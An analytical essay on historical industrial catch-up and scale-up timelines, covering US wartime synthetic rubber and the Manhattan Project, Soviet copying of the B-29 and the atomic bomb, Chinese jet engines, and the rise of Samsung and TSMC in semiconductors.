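The doubling times for 1942 and 1943 are so short mainly because output started from almost nothing. For the same reason, any average multiplier, such as Denain and Rivière's 4.65 a year, depends heavily on the first year chosen. The dates are more informative. The first big butadiene plant was completed about 16 months after Pearl Harbor, and output took more than another year to approach the planned rate.

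Conant and colleagues had hoped for 400,000 tons of Buna S in 1943, but warned that a four-month delay would bring the total below 200,000, which is what happened. The committee had worried most about the supply of construction materials, because the factories were competing for steel and equipment with the rest of a $17 billion wartime building programme.

Once butadiene became plentiful, other parts of the chain held up production. Buna S took up to a third more labour to process than natural rubber, and from January to August 1944 the milling machines in the rubber factories could not keep up. Later that year the factories were short of workers, and in early 1945 they had to cut production from seven days a week to six for lack of carbon black. Natural rubber also ran low, and by the end of 1944 only about 94,000 long tons were left, while synthetic rubber that the factories could not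 use was piling up. The committee's experts had expected natural rubber to make up about 10% of the total needed, but at the end of the war it was about 30%, and heavy truck and aircraft tyres often contained no synthetic rubber. The programme would have done better with somewhat less polymerization capacity and more of everything that came after it.

Accounts differ on how much the rubber shortage affected the fighting. Field argues that it probably made an invasion of France in 1943 impossible. The official in charge of rubber at the War Production Board said in November 1945 that a lack of rubber had not delayed any military operation. Field's estimate is crude because it treats the whole rise in American rubber use between 1943 and 1944 as the extra rubber an invasion required. Landing craft, which an invasion also needed, were scarce too.

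### Building the atomic plants before the research was finished

The Manhattan Project had less to copy. German and Soviet factories had shown that synthetic rubber could be mass-produced, but nobody had made more than traces of the materials an atomic bomb required. In May 1942 the scientists directing the American effort, including Conant, had several possible ways to produce these materials and could not tell which would work first, so they recommended going ahead with every method. The Army took over construction that summer, and General Leslie Groves took command in September.

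Groves and the scientists soon dropped the centrifuge process and added a different one in 1944. The Army's official history (Office of the Chief of Military History, 1985) covers four processes that reached full scale. Three enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The fourth produced plutonium in reactors at Hanford, Washington, after a pilot reactor ran at Oak Ridge.

| Plant | Work began on site | First operation | Interval |
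|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot reactor, Oak Ridge | February 1943 | November 1943 | 9 months |
| Electromagnetic plant, Oak Ridge | February 1943 | January 1944 | 11 months |
| Gaseous diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | mid-1943 | January 1945 | about 18 months |
| Thermal diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | July 1944 | September 1944 | about 2 months |
| Production reactors, Hanford | March 1943 | September 1944 | 18 months |

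These dates are when the first section of each plant started working, and full output came later. The Manhattan District's own history (1946) gives 31 March 1945 as the official end of construction at Hanford, six months after the first reactor started.

Building several processes at once can save time when any of them might fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of three processes takes two years to build and has a 50% chance of working. Trying them one after another could take six years. Building all three together gives a chance of 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, that at least one works after two years, but costs up to three times as much as building one. The advantage shrinks if all three could fail for the same reason, such as a lack of electricity.

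Groves also overlapped research and construction. Normally, engineers would run a pilot plant, learn from it and then design the full-sized version. The pilot reactor at Oak Ridge first ran in November 1943, eight months after construction began at Hanford. This shortened the schedule, but any mistakes the researchers made then had to be fixed in a partly built factory.

This happened more than once. The first section of the electromagnetic plant failed in late 1943 because its magnets were faulty, and Groves had to send them back to the manufacturer in Milwaukee. At the gaseous diffusion plant, work began before anyone had a satisfactory version of a crucial component. In January 1944 Groves chose a new design for it and had workers strip and re-equip the factory that was going to make the old one. The plant took another year to start.

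The first reactor at Hanford shut down on its own soon after starting, for a reason its designers had not foreseen. DuPont's engineers had insisted on building in more capacity than the physicists thought necessary, and using it solved the problem. Without it, the project might have had to rebuild the reactors. Like the extra processes at Oak Ridge, the spare capacity helped protect the project from the risks of building before the research was finished.

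The thermal diffusion plant took only about ten weeks to start operating because its builders copied a pilot plant that the Navy had already run. They could also take steam from the gaseous diffusion plant's power station, which was ready long before the rest of that plant. Leaks and other faults then delayed full operation by another six months, until March 1945.

In the summer of 1945, none of the three uranium plants could have produced enough enriched uranium by itself. The operators ran them as successive stages of one process, although planners had first thought of them as alternatives. Some of this spending still looks wasteful in retrospect. The thermal diffusion plant shut in September 1945, after a year. The electromagnetic plant cost almost half a billion dollars, and the government had closed most of it by the end of 1946 because gaseous diffusion was cheaper. Discarded equipment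 and rework were clearer waste, and much of that came from starting before the designs were ready.

### What money and priority bought

By the end of the war, Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. American Affairs puts the rubber programme's cost at about a third of the Manhattan Project's, while NIST, the government's standards laboratory, says the country spent as much on rubber as on the bomb. The difference seems to be whether they count operating costs. The 51 rubber plants cost about $700 million to build, which is about a third of what the bomb cost, and two years of operation brings the total to roughly the same amount as the bomb.

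The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944, about 6% as many as the aircraft industry and its subcontractors had employed a few months earlier. Like the aircraft industry, it could draw on a much larger economy. Groves could use the government's highest priority rating when other orders stood in the way. Copper was too scarce for the electromagnets at Oak Ridge, so the project borrowed about 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury.

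Priority moved scarce goods from one project to another without creating more of them. The rubber plants needed the same boilers, valves, pumps and heat exchangers as the plants making aviation fuel, so one programme had to wait for the other. Rubber usually had the better claim, but the official responsible for petroleum resented this and sometimes got his way.

Spending more did little to shorten other delays. Guayule grew no faster, and operators still had to run a new kind of factory to discover its faults. High priority did not keep people in their jobs either. Construction workers at Oak Ridge left at more than twice the rate of the operating staff, and many complained about living conditions.

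Both programmes depended on companies that already knew how to build and run large plants. Union Carbide operated the alcohol-based butadiene plant at Institute and the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. DuPont, which had developed neoprene, built and ran Hanford. Engineers from M. W. Kellogg, which designed oil refineries, planned the gaseous diffusion plant, and General Electric, Westinghouse and Allis-Chalmers supplied electrical equipment. Much of the power came from public dams and power stations in the Tennessee and Columbia river basins, many of them begun in the 1930s. Conant and colleagues wrote that the rubber programme was possible only because of the country's highly developed technical skill.

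This makes three years a poor estimate for a builder who lacks such an industry. The United States created new products and processes, but it could order most of the pumps, motors and steel from existing factories and hire engineers who had built chemical plants before. The Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, had much less of this to draw on but had an American design to copy.

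## Reverse engineering in the Soviet Union and China

The Soviet Union began its two most urgent arms projects of the late 1940s with a good deal of help from American work, obtained without American consent. Its engineers took apart American planes to develop a long-range bomber, and its physicists used reports from spies to develop an atomic bomb. *Reverse engineering*, or working out how to make something by studying a finished example, lets the copier skip some of the research and avoid designs that fail. Even so, both projects took roughly as long as the American originals because the Soviet Union also had to build up the industries behind them.

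### The Tu-4 bomber

In the spring of 1945 the Soviet air force had as many as 15,000 aircraft, but only about 32 usable four-engined bombers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*. Stalin had asked the United States for heavy bombers three times, and it had refused. On 29 July 1944, an American B-29 returning from a raid on Manchuria made an emergency landing at Vladivostok. Two more landed later that year and a fourth crashed. The Soviet Union kept the planes. It also interned the crews, because it was not yet at war with Japan and did not want to provoke it.

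Nearly a year passed before anyone began to copy the B-29s. A navy test pilot relabelled the switches with the help of an English dictionary, and flight tests ran through the first half of 1945. That June, Stalin ordered that an exact copy, later named the Tu-4, be built within two years.

| Date | Step | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| July 1944 | First B-29 lands at Vladivostok | – |
| June 1945 | Stalin orders the copy | 0 |
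| April 1946 | Factory at Kazan receives the drawings | 10 months |
| February 1947 | First Tu-4 leaves the factory | 20 months |
| May 1947 | First flight | 23 months |
| 1949 | Large-scale squadron service | about 4 years |

Stalin gave the job to Andrei Tupolev and cancelled the long-range bomber that Tupolev was already designing. Tupolev thought his plane could beat the B-29 on range and payload, but it was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). Soviet suppliers did not yet make that equipment, so a better airframe would not have solved the problem.

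Tupolev's team took one B-29 apart, kept a second for reference and left the third flying. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draftsmen made 40,000 drawings of them. Some 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes took part. Each ministry had to name a senior official to answer to Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's feared security chief, for late or faulty parts. According to CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, the design work took the first year and the first aircraft came in the second, with people working 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week.

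Stalin wanted an exact copy of the B-29 because a change to one part could force changes to many others. But Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses and could not match the plane's standard skin, which was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres). Engineers had to work out, part by part, whether a slightly thicker or thinner sheet would be strong enough. They used skins of 0.8 to 1.8 millimetres and still kept the plane's weight within about 1% of the original. Chemists also had to find out what each alloy, plastic, fabric and lubricant contained, and then factories had to learn to make these materials.

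The engine was largely an exception to the copying. Soviet firms had built American Wright engines under licence for years, and the designer Arkadiy Shvetsov had already developed more powerful versions. Tupolev used one of these in place of the B-29's own Wright engine. It gave slightly more power, but the early ones overheated and their propellers often failed. (The American engines had also caught fire a good deal.)

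The B-29's guns were aimed by remote control using an analogue computer, a system Western observers thought was beyond Soviet industry. A team under I. I. Toropov copied it successfully. But the Soviet Union could not make the plane's large tyres, so it sent agents to buy them on the Western war-surplus market. Evidently, how advanced a part looked was a poor guide to how hard it would be to supply.

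The first Tu-4s met Stalin's deadline, but they were not ready for service. Besides the engine trouble, the landing gear and the de-icing system kept failing. On one flight an engine caught fire and nine of the eleven crew parachuted out, but the fire died down and the pilot landed the plane. Output also stayed low until 1949. The table uses archive figures from the Russian aviation writer Nikolay Yakubovich, as given by Nuclear Companion.

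| Year | Tu-4s built | Yearly multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 17 | – | – |
| 1949 | 161 | 9.5 | about 4 months |
| 1950 | 312 | 1.9 | about 13 months |
| 1951 | 421 | 1.35 | about 28 months |
| 1952 | 368 | 0.87 | – |

Yakubovich counts 1,296 planes built, including a few in 1953. Other estimates go as low as 600. CBS News reports that 850 were built, while Smithsonian magazine puts the fleet at 845, so part of the disagreement may come from confusing the number built with the size of the fleet.

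Boeing took a little over two and a half years to get from the Army's request in early 1940 to the B-29's first flight in September 1942. The Tu-4, the Soviet copy, took about nine months less. But by Yakubovich's figures, the Soviet Union did not build its 500th Tu-4 until early 1951, about five and a half years after the order. American combat types begun in 1939 or later took about three years on average to go from the start of design to the 500th plane. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Americans were at war and the Soviet Union was recovering from one. Still, having a finished plane to copy seems to have helped much more with design than with increasing production.

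Copying the B-29 also left the Soviet Union with a 1944 design. By the time the Tu-4 was in service in large numbers, jets were making it obsolete, and fighters were shooting down American B-29s over Korea. The Tu-4 never had the range to bomb the United States and return.

The programme may have mattered more for its effect on suppliers. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits it with modernising the entire Soviet aircraft industry, down to the smallest parts maker. Smithsonian magazine also describes it as a route to rapid modernisation, though Soviet technology remained behind. By 1955, all three factories that had built the Tu-4 were making jet or turboprop bombers of Soviet design. Tupolev's own cancelled bomber would also have required better suppliers, but the B-29 gave each of them a working sample to match.

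### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet intelligence had a copy of a secret British report on the feasibility of an atomic bomb by October 1941, but the Soviet government did nothing with it. German armies were approaching Moscow, and Beria suspected a trap. The Stanford historian David Holloway describes the delay in *David Holloway's Interview* (Nuclear Museum, 2018). A small research project began under the physicist Igor Kurchatov in the autumn of 1942, but wartime recruiting was slow. As late as May 1945, Beria and Kurchatov were asking for only another 400 people.

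Stalin made building an atomic bomb the country's highest priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. Soviet scientists tested their first on 29 August 1949, four years later. The American programme had taken about three years from the Army's takeover in mid-1942 to its first test.

Espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb project months or even years, according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's account of Holloway's book. It gives 1951 or 1952 as the likely date for a bomb developed without stolen information, which would put the saving at about two or three years. The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how hard Stalin would have pushed without Hiroshima, which showed the world that a bomb was possible.

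Kurchatov wrote that the intelligence let the project bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the research. Yulii Khariton, who led the weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had chosen to copy the American design because they were under pressure to be quick. Soviet physicists could make good use of the information because they had been studying chain reactions since before the war. Secrecy reduced the benefit somewhat, because Kurchatov could not tell most colleagues about the spies. Instead, he suggested promising ideas at meetings and let them do the research again.

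Spies could not supply the uranium that the Soviet atomic project needed. The project had obtained very little during the war, as The New York Review of Books notes, and in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough. Russian scientists had prospected for radioactive minerals since the early twentieth century (Mellor 2021, *Soviet uranium boosters*), but the known deposits in Central Asia were undeveloped. A Soviet mission to Germany found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov thought had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Prospectors did not find large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany until 1946.

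Official figures for 1951 show how much of the project was mining and building.

| Work | People in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Mining in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | about 200,000 |
| Prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union | more than 100,000 |
| Construction | more than 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, reactors and enrichment plants | about 100,000 |

That is more than 600,000 people, or about five times as many as the Manhattan Project employed at its peak. Many of them were prisoners. Only about one in six worked in the laboratories and plants, where stolen information could help most directly.

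Building the factories and getting them to work took most of the remaining time. The first experimental reactor started on 25 December 1946, but the first production reactor did not work satisfactorily until the autumn of 1948, according to the Nuclear Museum. Faults also delayed the enrichment plant, which produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss the date. The rush also damaged the environment and workers' health, according to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Holloway's (2004) review of Kruglov's history of the industry.

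By 1945 the Soviet designers already had a detailed description of the American bomb, so a better one would probably not have brought the test forward by much. Progress on the mines and reactors determined the test date. The information they had could still have saved two or three years, because knowing early which plants to build let construction start sooner.

Kurchatov underestimated how long the Soviet bomb would take, but American officials overestimated it. Their first estimate, in October 1946, was that the Soviet Union would produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to a history published by the CIA. General Groves of the Manhattan Project believed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. Governments found uranium in many other places once they looked harder, so a shortage that seems fixed may partly reflect a lack of searching.

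### Chinese jet engines

China has had foreign jet engines to study for half a century. It bought a licence to make a Rolls-Royce fighter engine, the Spey, in 1975, and from 1992 it received Russian Su-27 fighters with modern engines. Its airlines flew Western jets throughout. Nearly all of these engines are *turbofans*, in which a fan at the front sends some of the air around the engine's hot core. Most of the air goes around the core in an airliner's engine, but much less does in the "low-bypass" engines that fighters use.

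In 2019 China still could not make a fully reliable engine for its best fighters. Mauro Gilli, who studies military technology, told Gady (2019) in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* that China had worked on low-bypass turbofans since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in the previous decade. Yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests, and its engineers did not know why.

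Engineers can measure the shape of a finished engine and, with some chemistry, identify its materials. It is much harder to work out how the maker cast a turbine blade without impurities or drilled every cooling hole to the same width. A tenth of a millimetre between a spinning part and its surroundings can affect whether the engine works. Stolen plans may not help much either, because they can be out of date, leave out the production procedures or contain instructions that only an experienced engineer would understand. The missing knowledge is tacit, like the knowledge Ford's new workers lacked at Willow Run, and the Gillis think it is now spread across thousands of people.

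Reliability also takes time to prove. The Gillis wrote in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1% chance of failure would be too high for the engine of a single-engined fighter. Suppose engineers want to be 95% sure that an engine fails less than once in 10,000 hours. If failures occur at random, the engineers need about 30,000 hours of running without a failure, because an engine that failed once every 10,000 hours on average would have only a 5% chance (*e*⁻³) of lasting that long. Ten test engines running day and night could run that many hours in about four months.

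Testing more engines at once does not make parts wear out sooner. A crack that appears only after 8,000 hours takes eleven months of continuous running to find, unless the engineers have a reliable way to speed up the damage. If they then change the part, they have to repeat much of the test. A builder who copies an engine without knowing the reasons for its details may have to repeat this process many times.

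China has made a lot of progress since 2019, more in military engines than in civil ones. In 2021 it publicly displayed J-20 stealth fighters with Chinese WS-10 engines in place of Russian ones. Work on the WS-10 had begun more than thirty years earlier, in the 1980s. Air forces rarely publish how often their engines fail or how long they last between overhauls, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far the reliability gap has closed.

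Civil engines have to meet stricter commercial standards, because airlines need them to run for many thousands of hours at low cost and regulators have to certify them. China designed and assembled the C919 airliner, but when it began carrying passengers in May 2023, its engines came from CFM International, an American-French joint venture. When the United States suspended exports of those engines for some weeks in mid-2025, China had no certified engine of its own to replace them.

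### Whether copying has become harder

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that the advantage of being a latecomer has shrunk greatly for advanced weapons. Scholars of international relations usually hold that latecomers have an advantage because they can use research that others paid for, avoid the first builder's mistakes, and spend what they save on improvements.

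They say that an imitator benefits only if it can fairly easily acquire the industry needed to use foreign designs, and if know-how spreads easily from the innovator. Both conditions held around 1900, when much innovation came from ingenuity and the main difficulty was paying for large-scale production. Japan's navy, for instance, relied mostly on British-built warships in 1905, but by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships faster and larger than their British counterparts.

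Rising complexity has weakened both conditions, in their view. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Each part can interfere with others. Among *n* parts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten times as many parts make about a hundred times as many pairs. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Finding them takes experience, which is hard to steal and fades if a firm stops using it.

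Gilli and Gilli test this on two cases. Imperial Germany quickly matched Britain's big-gun battleships despite several disadvantages. China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, even with foreign investment, trade and large-scale cyber espionage. They chose China partly because it should have been an easy case for the opposing theory.

The Tu-4 doesn't fit part of this argument. The B-29 had about 105,000 parts by the Soviet count, far more than the "hundreds" that Gilli and Gilli give for combat aircraft from only a few years earlier, yet the Soviet Union had a copy flying in under two years. Some of the gap must come from different ways of counting, which makes the number of parts a weak measure of difficulty. How precisely each part has to be made probably matters more. Soviet engineers could use aluminium of the wrong thickness, but a modern turbine blade has to be made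 far more precisely than that.

Two cases also leave room for other explanations, since battleships and stealth fighters differ in many ways besides complexity. The F-22's makers also keep much of its performance secret. If the argument is right, being first in military technology may bring a growing advantage, as The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019) points out.

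Most of the objections came from political scientists. One of them, Michael Horowitz, had earlier warned that military technology might become more "lootable" as it drew more on civilian products. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in the same journal (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019, *Correspondence*). According to the Gillis, the most common objection was that a country with enough political will can find a way. Mauro Gilli answered that some production methods take long experience to master, however much a government wants them, and gave China's engines as the example.

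Political will does seem to be necessary, though. *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter* compares China's stealth fighters with three national jet programmes that failed. In Argentina, the paper explains, the Pulqui-II fighter depended on President Juan Perón's support, and its prospects ended with the coup that removed him in 1955. China, by contrast, kept paying for engines through decades of poor results.

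Another objection is that a copy can be useful without being as good as the original. Testimony from 2014 in USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* described most Chinese weapons as worse than the best Western ones but good enough for many buyers, and much cheaper. It partly credited espionage, along with sustained spending and better manufacturing. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of China's current military strength to absorbing technology from elsewhere. But this includes buying foreign systems and drawing on civilian industry as well as reverse engineering and theft, so it does not show that copying alone is easy.

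China's more recent weapons weaken the Gillis' forecast that China would not erode American military superiority any time soon. War on the Rocks says China is surging ahead in military modernisation, citing the unveiling of the J-36 stealth fighter and the Type 076 assault ship. The J-36 appears to have three engines, while fighters normally have one or two. That might mean China still lacks a powerful enough engine, although a very large aircraft might need three anyway.

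These advances weaken the Gillis' forecast more than their explanation. They accepted that some countries might catch up with time and effort, and China had been building up its own engineers and suppliers for decades by the time the new aircraft appeared. Andrea Gilli also acknowledged that 3D printing might make some components easier to reproduce, because it turns technical know-how into written instructions for standard machines. He did not expect it to produce whole engines or solve the problems of getting parts from different makers to work together.

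## How South Korea and Taiwan caught up in chips

South Korea and Taiwan both started far behind in chips and reached the front of the industry. Their firms could license foreign designs, buy foreign machines and sell to foreign customers, whereas the Soviet engineers who copied the B-29 had no help from Boeing. In South Korea, Samsung had a working memory chip seven months after starting work on one and became the largest producer in about nine years. Taiwan licensed American technology in 1976, and its main chipmaker, TSMC, founded in 1987, took roughly three decades to reach the leading process generation.

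### Samsung's first memory chips

From the mid-1960s, American and Japanese firms used cheap Korean labour to assemble simple electronic devices. In 1974 Ki-Dong Kang, an engineer who had worked for Motorola, founded the first Korean-owned chip company. It soon ran short of money, and Samsung bought it (Ali and Park, 2012, *A study on the process model of knowledge absorptive capacity*). Kang gave many Korean engineers their first experience of designing and making chips.

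In 1983 Samsung decided to mass-produce DRAM, the chips that hold a computer's working data. A government research institute had advised against it, arguing that a country needed more than 100 million people, an income above $10,000 a head and enough demand at home to absorb half the chips it made. Japan was the only country in East Asia that qualified (Shin 2015, *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*). One senior official privately predicted that chips would be the first business failure of Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul.

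Samsung licensed the designs of its first two DRAM generations from the American company Micron, and technology for other memory chips from Sharp of Japan, according to *The Case Study on Joint R&D of 4M DRAM Technology in Korea* (Joo, 2019). It began work on a 64K chip, which stores about 64,000 bits, in May 1983 and had a working one on 1 December, according to Asia Business Daily's *What Are the "Tokyo Declaration" and the "New Management Declaration"?* Its factory at Giheung, south of Seoul, was complete the following May. Construction took six months, when two to three years was normal, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*.

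Both articles say that this cut Korea's lag from about ten years to four. That overstates what Samsung had learned, because the company was working from Micron's design. Meanwhile, six Japanese firms were already sending customers samples of the next generation, 256K chips, in June 1983, according to the newspaper article *256K RAM chip samples out*.

The table shows how the lag shrank. Ali and Park take the dates from the Korean scholar Linsu Kim. Each generation stores four times as much as the one before, and "M" stands for about a million bits.

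| DRAM generation | First in the US or Japan | First in Korea | Korea's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 1979 | 1983 | 4 years |
| 256K | 1982 | 1984 | 2 years |
| 1M | 1985 | 1986 | 1 year |
| 4M | late 1987 | early 1988 | 6 months |
| 16M | early 1990 | mid-1990 | 3 months |
| 64M | late 1992 | late 1992 | none |
| 256M | mid-1995 | early 1995 | ahead |

These are roughly the dates of the first working chips, and mass production takes longer to reach. Samsung took only four months to go from a finished circuit design to a working 1M chip, according to *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009). Korean engineers had a working 4M chip in February 1988, but they needed another year to make a version ready for mass production, and even then the target yield was only 20%. That may be why ETRI, the Korean state institute that coordinated the work, puts the lag for this generation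 at a year instead of six months. The last row is also uncertain, because Samsung's company history dates its 256M chip to August 1994.

### From working chips to the largest market share

Samsung's early years in memory were expensive. When Korean firms began to ship 64K chips, Japanese producers were accused of selling below cost to drive them out of the market. In January 1986 Texas Instruments sued Samsung and several Japanese companies for infringing its memory patents. The Japanese firms owned patents on improvements to memory chips, so they could countersue, and settled in 1987. Samsung had no comparable patents to bargain with. Joo writes that it lost in court and suffered heavy losses.

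A trade dispute between the United States and Japan then helped Samsung. In 1986 the two countries agreed on what amounted to a minimum price for DRAM. Prices of 256K chips stopped falling and rose slightly over the next three years, which gave the Korean firms time to earn back some of their investment. Samsung could also draw on the rest of its business group. Shin thinks this mattered a great deal, because Korean chipmakers were investing more than half of their sales revenue in the 1980s.

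By then foreign companies saw Samsung as a rival and had become reluctant to license their newest technology. The government responded in October 1986 by bringing together ETRI, universities, Samsung and two Korean competitors in a joint project to develop the 4M chip. The government gave Samsung extra money for being ahead, and in return passed Samsung's results on to the other two companies.

Scholars disagree about how much the state contributed. Shin says Samsung acted on its own initiative while officials were doubtful. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that says the government paid for the vast majority of Korean semiconductor research through the 1980s. Both accounts could be right, because factories cost more than research. Two ministries drew up rival budgets of 79 and 98 billion won for the 4M project,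 while Samsung had already put almost 250 billion won into its two chip plants by the end of 1984.

Investment alone would not have closed the gap, because the leading firms kept improving their chips. Japanese firms had learned this in the 1970s. When they had nearly matched the American 1K chip, the Americans brought out a 4K chip, and when they had nearly matched that, a 16K chip. They caught up only when they developed the 16K and 64K generations at the same time. Samsung did the same with the 4M and 16M chips, and later worked on three generations at once. Developing generations in parallel saved time but required much more money up front, as it had when General Groves overlapped research and construction in the Manhattan Project.

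Samsung also took two technical risks that turned out well. The first was moving early from six-inch to eight-inch silicon wafers, which have about 1.8 times the area. The new production lines normally cost 1.4 times as much per wafer, but Samsung paid only 1.2 times as much because equipment makers offered discounts during a recession. Its investment per unit of output therefore fell by about a third.

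The other risk was in choosing where to put the tiny capacitors that each store one bit, which no longer fitted on a flat surface. Engineers could dig trenches for them or stack them upwards. Samsung chose stacking, while Toshiba and NEC, the two largest producers, chose trenches, ran into falling yields and had to switch halfway through. The leading manufacturers had been evenly split between the two methods, so some of Samsung's success was probably luck.

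Samsung became the largest producer of DRAM in 1992 and of all memory chips in 1993. Shin attributes this more to mass production than to invention. Toshiba had a sample of the 16M DRAM chip slightly earlier, and its sample was much faster, but Samsung was the first to mass-produce the chip, in 1991. Samsung kept design and production on one site and had engineers from every stage work together during development. When a fault appeared, they investigated several likely causes at once, while other firms usually checked them one after another. AI systems could plausibly investigate even more causes at once, but each test would still take as long as the chip took to make.

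The know-how behind this was partly tacit, and people could take it with them to another company. In 2001 a senior Samsung engineer left for the struggling Korean chipmaker Hynix and set up Samsung's production system there. Shin considers this crucial to Hynix's recovery a few years later. Asia Business Daily reports that the company, now SK Hynix, has since beaten Samsung to mass production of at least one DRAM generation.

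### Taiwan's longer route

Taiwan's government led the country's chip effort from the start because the island had no large business groups like Samsung. In March 1976 its Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) signed a licensing agreement with the American electronics company RCA, and a month later it sent 19 young engineers to RCA for training, according to Taiwan Today. ITRI then ran a pilot plant and passed what it learned to private companies.

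Goldberg and colleagues describe the pilot plant's technology as getting steadily closer to the frontier. Morris Chang, who took over ITRI in 1985 and later founded TSMC, remembers it falling further behind. In SEMI's *Oral History Interview Morris Chang*, he says RCA's technology was about one generation behind when Taiwan licensed it, and ITRI was two and a half generations behind by 1987. If a generation lasted three to four years, as it did in memory chips, the lag in 1987 was roughly eight to ten years. Chang's reasons are that RCA was not a leading chipmaker and that ITRI's technology, though it did improve in those years, could not improve as fast as Intel's or Texas Instruments' because ITRI was a laboratory without commercial production.

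When Taiwan hired Chang, it gained the experience of his 25 years at Texas Instruments. In 1958, a few months after joining the company, he was running a production line that made almost no working transistors. He kept altering the temperatures, pressures and materials, using his knowledge of physics to guess what to try next, and the yield suddenly rose to 25–30%. In the late 1960s he worked out a pricing policy based on the learning curve, under which the company cut its prices every quarter, even when customers had not asked for it, in order to sell more, learn faster and bring down costs.

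TSMC opened in February 1987 with $220 million. Taiwan's government supplied 48%, the Dutch company Philips about 27% and a dozen Taiwanese investors the rest, as Chang recalls in Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang* (2007). TSMC was the first company to work purely as a *foundry*, a factory that makes chips designed by its customers.

Chang says TSMC's first four years were "touch and go". Growth came in the 1990s from *fabless* companies, which design chips but have no factories. One was Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, interviewed Chang at the museum. By Huang's figures, TSMC grew by an average of 43% a year over its first 20 years, doubling about every 23 months, and reached revenues of about $10 billion. For much of that time it put all its profits into new capacity.

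This growth came long before technical leadership. Wccftech's *Former TSMC Executive Shares Company's Secret Efforts To Beat Intel* quotes TSMC's former head of research as telling colleagues that Intel was generations ahead. TSMC could grow while behind because it sold several process generations at once, and many customers did not need the newest. According to SemiWiki, Intel expected its chips to succeed in phones as they had in laptops, but they did not. Phone makers bought chips from fabless designers, which relied on foundries to make them.

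Late in the COVID-19 pandemic, the think tank Employ America wrote that TSMC had overtaken Intel and the United States had lost its technological lead. It blamed decades of American underinvestment in factories and skilled workers. So TSMC caught up in three decades partly because Intel slowed down, and a leader that kept up its pace might have stayed ahead for longer.

### What they could buy

Neither Samsung nor TSMC built the whole supply chain. In 1989, when Korea was already a major DRAM producer, it imported 97% of its chipmaking equipment and 90% of its materials. It also exported about 90% of its chips, so it did not need a large electronics industry at home to buy them. Japan, by contrast, had an established machinery industry, and by 1980 about half of the equipment its chipmakers bought was Japanese. Korea saved time by buying equipment and materials from abroad, because its engineers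 could concentrate on making chips.

Korean companies could buy knowledge too. The three main chip companies made 22 technology agreements with foreign firms, mostly American, between 1983 and 1985. They also bought companies in the United States, which gave them access to experienced engineers. Samsung (2012) says its American subsidiary developed a 256K chip independently of the team in Korea.

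American firms sold chip technology to South Korea and Taiwan because US antitrust policy encouraged licensing and both were Cold War allies. Japanese companies shared much less with Korean ones because they saw them as future competitors. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

Both companies still depend on foreign tools. They need ASML's EUV machines to make their most advanced chips, and the American toolmaker Applied Materials is a partner at Samsung's new research complex at Giheung. Neither country has reached independence, after about four decades in Samsung's case and five in Taiwan's.

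### How experience spreads between chipmakers

Goldberg and colleagues tried to measure how much chipmakers learn from their own production and how much from production abroad. They used 17,089 survey responses from fabless companies, which reported the prices and quantities of the wafers they ordered between 2004 and 2019. The sample covers about a fifth of the wafers foundries made for these companies. It excludes memory chips, so it is more relevant to TSMC's business than to Samsung's.

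Foundries don't publish their costs, so the economists inferred these from prices, using a model of how a foundry sets prices when it knows that producing more now will lower its costs later. In the model, the cost of a wafer is proportional to *H*^(−0.36), where *H* is experience:

*H* = 1 + *own output* + 0.18 × *own output of other generations* + 0.14 × *other countries' output*

The first and last outputs are cumulative totals for a given process generation. Doubling *H* cuts the cost by about 22% (2^(−0.36) ≈ 0.78). A foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer of its own as from one made abroad (1/0.14 ≈ 7). But the rest of the world has often made more than seven times as many wafers as the foundry, so the foundry may learn more in total from foreign production than from its own.

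The estimated learning rate depends heavily on which kinds of learning the model allows.

| Sources of learning allowed | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own output of the same generation | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also own output of other generations | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
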